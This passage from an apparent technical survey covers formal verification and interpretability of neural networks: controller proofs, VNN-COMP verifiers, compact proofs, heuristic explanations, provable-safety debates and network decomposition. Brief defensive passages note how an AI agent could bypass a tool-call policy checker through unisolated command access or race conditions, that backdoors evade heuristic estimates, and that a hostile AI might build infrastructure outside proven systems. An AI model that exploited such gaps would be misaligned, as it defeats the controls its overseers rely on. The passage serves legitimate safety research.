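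The third way is to prove beforehand that the network always satisfies the condition, so that it can run without a monitor. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, reduce this to a question about a single decision. For the car, it would be whether

d > v² / (2B) → N(d, v) is in the envelope

holds for every gap and speed, where N is the network. If a solver proves this, the existing dL proof extends the result to trips of any length. Tools that simulate the network and the car together usually give guarantees for only a few seconds of driving.

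Teuber and colleagues tried the method on a standard test problem in which networks advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. They proved that some scenarios were safe for unlimited time. In the unsafe scenarios, they found every region of states in which the networks gave bad advice.

Prebet and colleagues studied a car on a highway with another car ahead or behind in the same lane. They proved the control envelope safe for trips of any length, even if reaction time and braking power varied within limits. But two networks trained for the task failed verification, with many counterexamples. The simulator used for training didn't match the specification, so a network could learn to drive well in simulation and still break a rule that the simulator didn't enforce. Prebet and colleagues regard such mismatches as a major obstacle to safe neural controllers.

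#### Where the distance comes from

All these proofs take numbers such as the gap and the speed as given. In a real car, another neural network may estimate the gap from camera images, and the proofs don't cover that network. Engineers can allow for an error of known size. If the estimate might be up to 2 metres too high, the backup should take over at 44.8 metres instead of 42.8. But if the network doesn't recognise a stopped lorry, even a correct monitor will let the car accelerate into the lorry, because the monitor never receives a small gap. To rule this out, someone would have to specify which images contain a lorry.

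### Policies on an AI agent's tool calls

An AI agent built on a language model acts through tool calls, which are structured requests for actions such as reading a file, sending an email or making a payment. A separate program can check each call against a formal policy before running it, much as DATUM checks commands to a drone.

Suppose a customer-service agent can issue refunds. The policy might allow refund(order, amount) only if the amount is positive, the order belongs to the customer in the conversation, and

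already refunded + amount ≤ price

If an order cost £60 and the customer has already been refunded £40, the checker allows a refund of £20 and blocks one of £30. The checker must get the customer's identity and earlier refunds from the company's records, because a customer could persuade the model to misstate them. If every refund passes through the checker, total refunds on an order can never exceed its price, whatever text the model produces. The proof is again by induction, with this inequality as the invariant.

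The proof also holds only if the checker finishes recording one refund before it considers the next. Otherwise two £20 requests could arrive together, both pass, and bring the total to £80. The agent must also have no other route to the payment system. If it can run arbitrary commands on a computer that holds the payment password, it can bypass the policy, so enforcing the policy also requires isolating the agent.

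Calls that are harmless separately can be harmful in combination. An agent may have good reasons to read confidential files and to email people outside the company, but emailing them after reading a confidential file could leak a secret. A policy that forbids outside email once the agent has read such a file prevents leaks through email, but it also blocks every harmless outside email from then on.

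The content of an email is harder to control. A checker can compare the recipient's address with a list, but the body is free text. The braking rule worked because an inequality separated the recoverable states from the rest, and the laws of motion predicted where each action would lead. Nobody has an inequality that separates honest advice from misleading advice, or equations that predict what a reader will do next. The checker can always block the email, but it has no comparable rule for deciding when to do so.

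## Stating and proving properties of an existing neural network

A checker on tool calls limits what an AI agent can do, but it proves nothing about the network that makes the calls. To prove something about the network, researchers can treat it like any other existing code. They write a precondition for its inputs and a postcondition for its outputs, then use a tool to prove that every permitted input gives a permitted output. In some ways this is easier than verifying a kernel, because a network has no pointers, locks or interrupts. The hard parts are finding a postcondition worth proving and covering every permitted input.

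### Which properties have a formal statement

Most of the research concerns local robustness, which means stability under small changes to one input. For an image x and a limit ε, the claim about a network N is:

for every x′ in which no pixel value differs from x by more than ε, N(x′) = N(x)

Brightness usually runs from 0 to 255, so ε = 2/255 lets every pixel value change by up to two levels. The claim is precise, but it covers only images that close to one original. It also doesn't require the label to be correct, so a network that labels every image a cat is perfectly robust.

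A rule that relates inputs to outputs can cover a wide range of situations. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks* describes a set of networks that give steering advice for ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. Each network's five inputs describe the positions, directions and speeds of two aircraft. A typical rule is that if the other aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching, the network must not advise that all is clear. Each condition is a range of input values, so a proof of the rule covers every situation in those ranges, including ones nobody simulated.

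If a program P already gives the right answers, the claim about a network N can be that N(x) = P(x) for every x in a declared domain, meaning the exact set of inputs checked. For a network that finds the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, the domain has 64⁴ inputs, or about 16.8 million, and P is one line of code. P can also be another network, such as the version of N from before someone altered it.

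"Recognises pedestrians" has no agreed formal statement. Engineers describe the task through examples instead, and the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) identifies a need for research into better tools for specifying what data such components require. "Does no harm" is even harder to state formally, because harm depends on people and later events that are not among the network's inputs. Having a model write the specification doesn't solve this. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that automatic translations of plain language into formal specifications tend to be well formed but often have the wrong meaning.

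*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual competition for network verifiers that includes an attempt to specify something about meaning. Researchers took sentences that a classifier should recognise, such as questions asking whether the speaker is a robot, and generated rewordings of each. They converted every version into a list of 30 numbers and, for each sentence, drew the smallest box containing all its versions. The verifier has to prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. A new rewording may fall outside the box, and the proof doesn't cover the separate network that turns sentences into numbers.

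### Bounds on a two-neuron network

Even a small range of inputs contains too many values to test one by one. Bound propagation calculates with whole ranges instead. Take a network with one input, x, and two neurons that use ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero:

h₁ = ReLU(x)

h₂ = ReLU(−x)

y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and the claim is that y never exceeds 1.5. The input to each neuron lies between −1 and 1, so each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, and their sum, y, lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the claim. For y to reach 2, x would have to be 1 and −1 at once. The calculation treats h₁ and h₂ as independent, although both depend on the same x.

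Splitting the range of x at zero recovers the bound of 1 on y. If x is at least 0, then h₂ is 0. If x is at most 0, then h₁ is 0. In both cases, y is at most 1.

In a larger network, every neuron whose input could be positive or negative may need two cases, so n such neurons can produce 2ⁿ combinations, or about 10¹⁵ for fifty neurons. Verifiers avoid most of these with branch and bound. They calculate bounds for a case, drop it if the bounds prove the claim, and split it otherwise. This works well on many networks but can't be fast on all of them unless P = NP. One VNN-COMP benchmark illustrates why by turning 3-SAT logic puzzles into small networks, so that a property of the network holds only if the puzzle has no solution. A verifier that was fast on every network could quickly determine whether any such puzzle has a solution, which is an NP-complete problem.

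Better bounds reduce the number of splits. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) never rises above the straight line (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) never rises above (−x + 1)/2. Adding the two lines gives

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1

The x terms cancel, which proves the claim without any splitting. Linear bounds like these are still loose in places. When x is 0, y is 0, but the lines allow anything up to 1. Each layer's bounds are computed from the previous layer's, so they usually get looser with depth.

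### What verifiers can handle in 2026

The main track of VNN-COMP 2026 had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound. It solved 94% of the problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that uses linear bounds without branch and bound, produced only 544 proofs, though it also ran without a graphics processor. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with Claude Code, came second.

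The 94% is partly a matter of selection, because a benchmark enters the main track only if at least half the participants vote for it. The networks in the competition vary greatly in size:

| Network | Parameters | Inputs that can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | 30 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 |
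| Image generators | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,000 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify, because difficulty also depends on how many inputs can vary and by how much. In one benchmark for indoor robots, the permitted changes include moving the camera by a hundredth of a millimetre. Even VGG16 has far fewer parameters than a large language model.

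Attention makes transformers harder to verify. An attention head computes each score as the dot product of two vectors that both depend on the input, then turns the scores into proportions by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. Bounds that ignore the connection between the two vectors loosen quickly. For example, if all we know is that the numbers a and b each lie between −1 and 1, their product could be as low as −1, but if we also know they are always equal, it can't be negative. Researchers are still working on this problem in papers such as *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) and *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026).

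#### Training a network to be verifiable

Developers can make proofs easier by using certified training, which penalises a network for loose bounds around each training image as well as for wrong answers. However, this lowers accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, networks trained only for accuracy can exceed 95%. Ladner and colleagues report that a network trained to withstand changes of two brightness levels classified 83.5% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove robustness for 66.0%. For changes of eight levels, the figures fell to 57.2% and 35.5%.

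A wider network for the two-level task got 85.4% of images right, but the verifier could prove only 60.3%. It timed out on 14.3% of the images, compared with 6.6% for the narrower network, which is enough to explain the lower proof rate. Certified training also produces a new system designed for proof, as with seL4, and leaves the old network unverified, which makes it less of a retrofit.

#### Trusting the verifier

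Anyone relying on a verifier's result has to trust the verifier itself. The organisers counted one wrong answer or missing counterexample from α,β-CROWN, 94 from NeuralSAT and 955 from Agate, an early-stage tool with a late bug in how it wrote out counterexamples. A claim that no counterexample exists is harder to check than a counterexample, which can be checked easily by running the network on it. The organisers hope eventually to require tools to support such claims with a proof that a separate program can check.

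### Exact arithmetic and rounded numbers

Most of these proofs concern a network that computes with exact numbers. Real networks use floating point, which keeps only a limited number of digits, so the order of operations can change the result. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding, while subtracting first gives 1. Different processors and software libraries add numbers in different orders, so the same weights can give slightly different outputs on two machines.

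VNN-COMP has had contradictory results because earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that missed the stated conditions by a small tolerance. One tool could prove a property while another "disproved" it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, the input has to meet the conditions exactly, and the organisers run it on a fixed version of the software. If the output breaks the property only when they allow an error of 0.0001, the tool gets its points but can't overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases still depend on the details of the machine.

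A proof can allow for rounding by leaving a margin. In the two-neuron example, y is at most 1 in exact arithmetic and the claim allows 1.5, so rounding errors would have to total at least 0.5 to make the claim false. Some tools calculate these errors. PyRAT, which came third, is designed to be sound for floating-point arithmetic when it runs on an ordinary processor.

### Shorter proofs from understanding the network

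Bound propagation uses little knowledge of how a particular network works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether such knowledge could shorten a proof. They used mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what algorithm a network's weights carry out. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head, no MLP and about 8,300 weights, to find the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the transformers were right on 99.92% of all possible inputs.

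For each method of proof, they wrote a program that takes the weights and returns a lower bound on this accuracy, then proved that the bound holds for any weights. The length of the complete proof is roughly the number of steps the program takes.

Examining the weights showed that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to into the output. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, so the largest usually gets most of the attention. The order of the four numbers hardly matters.

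| Method of proof | Average accuracy proved | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | about 140 trillion |
| Check only simplified inputs | 95.3% | about 34 million |
| Bound parts of the calculation separately | 34.9% | about 2 million |
| The same, with a correction for shared variables | 70.2% | about 2 million |

The second method works because a head averages what it reads. For the input 5, 20, 50, 10, the method only needs to check inputs that end in 10, contain 50 and use at most one other number from the original, because a mixture of 5 and 20 can't push the head's output further toward a wrong answer than the worse of the two would alone.

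The third method saves more work by finding the worst case of each part separately, which causes the same problem we saw in the two-neuron network. Suppose one part contributes y and another contributes −y, where y lies between 0 and 10. The total is always 0, but the separate minimums are 0 and −10, so the bound is −10. The correction moves most of the second part's dependence on y into the first part before taking the minimums. This doubled the accuracy the proof could guarantee.

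#### Leftover error

The remaining gap comes from parts of the weights in which no one has identified a pattern. One simple pattern, in which larger numbers get higher scores, explains almost all of the matrix that determines attention. It is around 600 times as strong as the next pattern, so treating the rest as a small error seems reasonable.

But that matrix is a product of several others. When Gross and colleagues simplified each one separately, they had to assume that the small errors combined in the worst possible way. Their limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed practically nothing about accuracy. They suspect that in many networks there is no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. That would be a serious obstacle for a model with a hundred layers, since the problem arose even with one.

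The method may be more useful for judging explanations than for guaranteeing safety. Among proofs of similar length, the bound tended to be tighter when the simplified pattern was closer to the real weights. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a way to test the accuracy and simplicity of any explanation of a network's mechanism.

### Estimates instead of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the compact-proofs project, drew a more pessimistic conclusion from it. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that provable guarantees for large networks are unworkable as a long-term goal. A proof has to rule out every harmful interaction between parts of the network, including coincidences that nobody has any reason to expect. It is often much harder to prove that there is no hidden pattern than to believe it. For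 example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but a tenth is the obvious estimate if the digits have no relevant pattern.

ARC proposes heuristic explanations, which use whatever structure people have found and openly assume the rest is random. Anyone who finds more structure can revise the estimate. For the transformers that find the largest number, a heuristic explanation estimated accuracy much more closely than the proofs did, because it approximated the leftover errors instead of assuming the worst case.

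To compare explanations, ARC adds the number of bits an explanation has to assume to the number of bits of surprise that remain in the behaviour given that explanation. ARC's example is a circuit of logic gates with eight inputs that always outputs "true". With no explanation, each of the 256 possible inputs is a separate one-bit coincidence, so the total is 256 bits. Noticing that the last gate is an OR, which outputs "true" three-quarters of the time on random inputs, adds 1 bit of assumption but reduces the total to about 107. The full explanation is that the circuit's bottom half is the exact opposite of its top half, so one of them is always true. This explanation takes 23 bits to describe and leaves no surprise.

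However, the estimate may be wrong. Treating the unexplained weights as random will miss a backdoor, a hidden trigger that someone has planted to make the network misbehave. ARC hopes to address this by building the explanation during training, so that it can account for whatever training puts into the weights. Even then, the estimate would depend on how thorough the search for structure was, whereas a proof's validity doesn't depend on how it was found.

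### The dispute over provable safety

Some researchers want proofs to do more than guarantee a classifier's accuracy. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose building AI systems that provably meet requirements set by people. They call this the only path that guarantees safe, controlled AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that at least matches human abilities). In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark says that harm has to be physically impossible, because trying to prevent it isn't enough against a superintelligent adversary.

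*Towards guaranteed safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, divides the task into three parts. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a specification defines which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the AI meets the specification in that model. In the proof about the braking car, the world model was the laws of motion and the specification was that the car must not hit the obstacle.

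#### Objections about the world and about harm

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that proofs apply to symbols and not to the world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but nobody proved that the landing would succeed. One analysis Dickson cites attributes only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software. Nobody has proved that self-driving cars won't crash either, despite heavy investment and an obvious commercial reason to do so.

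Dickson thinks the most serious threats are the hardest to model. To prove that a DNA sequence is harmless, someone would have to define harm and predict what the sequence could do in a human body. Predicting this would also require detailed data about that body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered only 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Misinformation is difficult even to define, since a genuine photograph can mislead people when it is out of context.

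#### Replies

Omohundro accepts most of the specific points in the comments on Dickson's post but rejects the conclusion, because the aim is to design new systems that people can verify, which is easier than verifying arbitrary ones. Omohundro concentrates on infrastructure, such as software without security holes and hardware that limits what an AI can run. An untrusted AI could propose designs with proofs attached, as in proof-carrying code. Another commenter objects that Dickson attacks a stronger claim than the proposals need. For example, proving that a DNA synthesiser can't make certain pathogens requires a list of sequences, not a simulation of the human body.

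Another commenter, who favours proof-carrying code, doubts that this goes far enough. A proof can establish what a program does, but proving that it will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database server would require a model of every system the program could reach, and the harmful requests might look normal. Others point out that a hostile AI might build its own infrastructure outside the protected one. Omohundro agrees that this could be a huge problem, and says the designs for a safe end state require all AIs to run on a single proven infrastructure.

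The record of software verification supports the narrower proposal, since the Little Bird helicopter's isolation held up against attackers. No comparable evidence supports the wider claim that proofs can guarantee an AI does no harm in the world. AI agents verified xv6, so Dickson's doubt that AI would help with formal modelling in time looks too pessimistic for software. But faster proving still doesn't supply a definition of harm or an accurate model of society.

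*Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) proves a different kind of limit. It defines a system as safe if it never makes a false claim, and trusted if people assume it is safe. Under these definitions, no safe and trusted system can match humans on every task, because a person can provably solve some problems that the system can't. The argument resembles Turing's proof that no program can solve the halting problem. The result still allows for systems that are safe and extremely capable but sometimes fail to answer, as a sound compiler validator does.

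### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on this approach since 2024. ARIA's *Funded projects* gives the programme's budget as £59 million. Dalrymple, the programme's first director, originally wanted to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical industries with mathematical guarantees. The hope was that governments and companies would then agree to deploy powerful AI only through "gatekeepers" that check such guarantees.

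ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) reports that Dalrymple has since cancelled the part of the programme that would have developed specialised AI for the task, because general models were improving faster than expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan that the new director, Ammann, published in May 2026, says that £18 million moved from that work to tools for writing, storing and checking formal models and proofs. Ammann also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The programme, which ends in late 2027, now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. As a demonstration, Dalrymple suggested a formally verified firewall for systems such as power grids, which is much closer to seL4 than to a proof about a language model.

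Ammann still hopes to cover neural networks that control physical systems. When a direct proof is too hard to find, one option is to train a second network, called a neural certificate, alongside the controller. The certificate might mark some of the system's possible states as safe. A verifier then has to prove that no marked state is a failure and that every step from a marked state leads to another marked state. If both hold, a system that starts in a marked state never fails, by the same induction as in the byte-copying loop. The difficult part is finding the invariant, which happens in training, and the training doesn't have to be trusted because the verifier checks the result. VNN-COMP includes a benchmark of this kind, called cersyve, in which the proof must cover every state within fixed limits. Its networks have between 1,000 and 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs.

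## Dividing a trained network into parts

The networks in these proofs are tiny compared with a large language model. When a program is too big to verify, engineers have often isolated one part, such as Linux's webcam parser, and worked only on that. The same approach requires a neural network to have a part that can be separated from the rest.

A software component is separable if it has a named interface that defines the meaning of each input and output, it keeps its working state private, and the rest of the program accesses it only through that interface. The webcam parser comes close, since its input and output have defined meanings and no other code reads its loop counters.

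An attention head or MLP has some private internals, since no other component directly reads its weights or, for a head, its attention pattern. It also has an interface of sorts, since it reads one vector from the residual stream and adds another. But even in a small language model, these vectors may contain 768 numbers, and nobody assigned a meaning to any of them.

The condition about callers fails outright, because all the components share the residual stream. If one head adds 3 to a number in the vector and another adds −1, later components receive the original number plus 2, with no record of which head added what.

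### Three features in two dimensions

Networks can also store more features than a vector has numbers, which researchers call superposition. A feature here is a property of the input, such as being in French, that the network represents as a direction. Three features fit into two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The network stores a set of features by adding up their directions. A later component reads one of them by taking the dot product of the stored vector with that feature's direction, and a ReLU replaces any negative result with zero.

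| Features present | Stored vector | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Storing three features in two dimensions can work perfectly when only one is present at a time and fail completely when all three are. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) describes small networks trained to represent five features in two dimensions. When features often occurred together, the network kept only the two most important, but when they were rare it could store more. A space with hundreds of dimensions has room for a great many almost perpendicular directions. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) states the usual assumption that dot products then recover each feature approximately.

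Superposition makes it hard to write a contract for one component. Suppose an engineer replaces the component that writes A with a program that sometimes writes A by mistake when only B is present. Each mistake lowers the reading for B from 1 to 0.5, so a later component that uses B but not A gets a bad input. The copying function's specification ruled out such damage by requiring that no byte outside the destination change. A component that writes A can't meet a similar condition, because anything written along A also changes the dot products for B and C.

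### Later layers that make up for a loss

Deleting part of a language model often has surprisingly little effect because later layers compensate, whereas no other function in Linux would start parsing descriptors if someone deleted the webcam parser. Researchers call this compensation self-repair and study it by ablation, which means removing a component or replacing its output with zero, an average or its output on other text.

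In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues ablated whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter model as it completed factual statements. They expected ablating a layer to do at least as much damage as losing that layer's direct contribution to the answer. For most prompts and layers, it did less. In their examples, a later attention layer contributed more after an earlier one was ablated.

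In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found the same for single heads on ordinary text. For example, if a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next token, and ablating it lowers that score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. The amount of self-repair varied widely from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

Part of this repair, possibly 30%, came from a rescaling step that divides the residual stream by roughly its own length. Removing a head usually makes the vector shorter, so the division leaves everything else slightly larger. Suppose the correct token's score is 15 and the remaining contributions grow by 2%. By Rushing and Nanda's formula, the score changes by

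0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21

even though no later component has done anything different.

#### Backup heads

Newer measurements show how misleading ablation can be. The small model GPT-2 uses three attention heads to help complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model normally scores the right name 2.57 higher than the wrong one. Ablating all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate.

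Gong and colleagues also proved that measuring each head in the intact model cannot always distinguish a backup from an irrelevant head. Their method compares the effect of ablating a head before and after the main heads are removed. It ranked a documented backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads, causing similar damage, the ranking no longer picked out the backups.

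It is tempting to picture a backup switching on when something breaks. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing switches on. They studied four models judging whether statements were true, in each of which one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. They varied the signal from these core neurons in steps, from its normal strength (λ = 1) through neutral (0) to the value it would have for the opposite answer (−1). The contribution E of a later component roughly followed a straight line:

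E = own + γλ

A component with own = 0.5 and γ = −1.5 normally contributes −1, which counts against the right verdict. With the core signal neutralised, it contributes 0.5. The same rule gives both values, though the change can seem like a response to the loss of the core signal. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those opposed the core in this way. Lines fitted to three settings predicted the settings between them fairly well, though another smooth curve might have done so too. The strength of the coupling correlated with how closely the two components' weights aligned.

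In this study, rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation the researchers checked. That is far below Rushing and Nanda's figure, but the two studies measured different components on different tasks.

A component that offsets another's error is like a caller that subtracts one because the function it calls has always returned one too many. Correcting the function breaks the caller, as Hyrum's law predicts. An engineer who replaces a head with a program therefore has to compare the program's output with the head's, as well as check the network's final answer, because later layers can hide the program's errors or bypass it.

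### Neurons as parts

The neurons in an MLP are obvious candidates for parts. Each produces a number, multiplies a fixed vector by it, and adds the result to the residual stream. But Anthropic (2023) considered the neuron an unnatural unit for people to study, because many neurons respond to unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition.

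In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that this was a misdiagnosis. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped find the circuit that first persuaded people of superposition. A circuit is a subset of a network's components that together carry out one behaviour. Cammarata now thinks the messy neurons in that early image model came mostly from flaws in its architecture.

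In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. A pole is a neuron's positive or negative range, counted separately. Some apparent mixtures make sense once their history is known. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on the cutoff below which activations are ignored and on what counts as one job.

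*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. One neuron, for example, responds to both the author of the fourth Gospel and a password cracker called John the Ripper, but it promotes the word "John" in both cases. A neuron's output also keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. This gives the residual stream something like a shared vocabulary, which is the closest a transformer comes to a named interface.

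#### How many neurons a prediction needs

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested a model that sends each token to a few of its many small MLPs, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero raised the model's average prediction error by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models needed when allowed the same rise in error. Larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000 neurons per token and the largest about 286,000. At one line per neuron, an account of how the largest model processes a single token would be more than 40 times as long as the source code of xv6.

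An account of one behaviour can be much shorter than an account of the whole network. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons are as sparse a basis as the features many researchers had used instead, which are learned by extra networks called sparse autoencoders.

Plausible explanations need testing, because it is easy to produce them by accident. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, point out that even causal analyses can yield convincing explanations of networks with random weights. Tigges and colleagues tested their descriptions and found that a second model, given only a neuron's description, could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is good evidence for a description, but it can't establish a precondition, which has to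 hold on every permitted input. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, notes that people study networks partly to anticipate behaviour in unexpected situations, which the tested text may not include.

#### Readable parts that don't come out

Even if most neurons are readable, they may not be separable. The model uses the "John" neuron for at least two unrelated facts, so replacing it to change one could alter the other. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they report that most of the methods they tested for "unlearning" hazardous knowledge seemed to hide it instead of removing it.

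A network can also use more than one direction to represent a single quantity. An analysis in the Transformer Circuits Thread describes how a model tracks the number of characters in a line to decide where to break it. The count corresponds to a position along a curve that bends through several dimensions, so no single neuron's direction would represent it.

### Transcoders and parameter decomposition

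A transcoder is a second network trained to imitate an MLP. It usually has many more units than the MLP, but only a few are active for any token. Researchers hope this makes each unit represent one concept. A cross-layer transcoder lets each unit contribute to the outputs of several layers.

Both kinds can be easier to read than the original, but they are approximations. A proof about a transcoder applies to the original network only if someone also bounds the difference between the two. Transcoders given more units also tend to split features, replacing one general unit with several narrow ones. In the extreme, a transcoder could have one unit for each training example. The number of parts therefore depends partly on how many units the researchers allowed.

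A leading method based on cross-layer transcoders also doesn't fully explain attention patterns, as Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) note in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. The general connections it finds between units are so noisy that researchers have to trace connections separately for each prompt. This is a problem for verification, which needs an interface that stays the same for every input.

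#### Splitting up the weights

Parameter decomposition divides the network's own weights. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + a small remainder

Each piece measures how far its input points along one direction, v, and outputs that amount along another, u. Training adjusts the pieces so that only a few matter for any given token. Removing any combination of the others, wholly or partly, should leave the output almost unchanged.

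The requirement covers any combination of pieces because pieces can cancel. If one piece adds 5 and another adds −5, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the result by 5, so both count as important. The requirement also discourages the splitting that affects transcoders, and giving the method more pieces didn't increase the number it used.

Braun and colleagues applied this to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. They obtained about 10,000 working pieces, of which an average of 205 mattered at each position in the text. With only the important pieces switched on, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 8% to 12% of its training. When an algorithm searched for the most damaging way to remove the supposedly unimportant pieces, the removals it found after 20 steps did moderate harm, and those it found after 160 steps ruined the predictions.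 The researchers doubt that complete resistance to such attacks is desirable. But a proof would need the claim that these pieces don't matter to hold for every combination, and it doesn't.

The comparison with transcoders somewhat favours parameter decomposition. Parameter decomposition lost less accuracy for a given number of active parts when each method used its usual training objective. This lead disappeared when both methods used the same objective, although the transcoders did worse when researchers judged them by an objective they had not been trained on.

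The pieces in the attention layers usually spanned several heads. For example, Braun and colleagues found that attending to the previous token was spread across heads. A program that replaced a single head would capture only part of such a computation.

### Networks trained to have separable parts

Developers can instead train a network to be easier to take apart. Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, trained transformers on Python code, and after each training step they set most of the weights in each matrix to zero, keeping only the largest. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections.

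They then looked for the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 simple tasks, holding the rest of the network at its average activations. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted text equally well. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance.

One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In an early MLP, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another has a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single mark. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where that second signal determines the closing mark. These parts have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. A person could inspect all 41.

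Other circuits were more complicated. The main parts of one that counts nested brackets had 283 connections. Still, the researchers understood it well enough to predict a failure. The circuit measures depth by averaging a bracket signal over all the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. Long lists did cause this error, both in this model and in dense models of similar ability.

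*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines networks at the level of single weights. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these sparse models can be explained individually, which is not true of dense models.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense ones of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect these models ever to match the most capable ones. Training a sparse model, like certified training, leaves the old network as it was.

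To study existing models, researchers trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them at each layer. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. These results are preliminary and cover two simple tasks in a four-layer model.

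### Activations without contracts

Even a well-chosen part of a network would have no contract like the ones gradual typing checks at boundaries, because any list of numbers of the right length is a valid activation vector.

The vector may not even determine which features it represents. In the two-dimensional example, A and B at strength 1 give (0.5, 0.87). Equal amounts of all three features cancel, so A and B at strength 2 with C at strength 1 give the same vector, and no test on the vector alone could tell the two cases apart.

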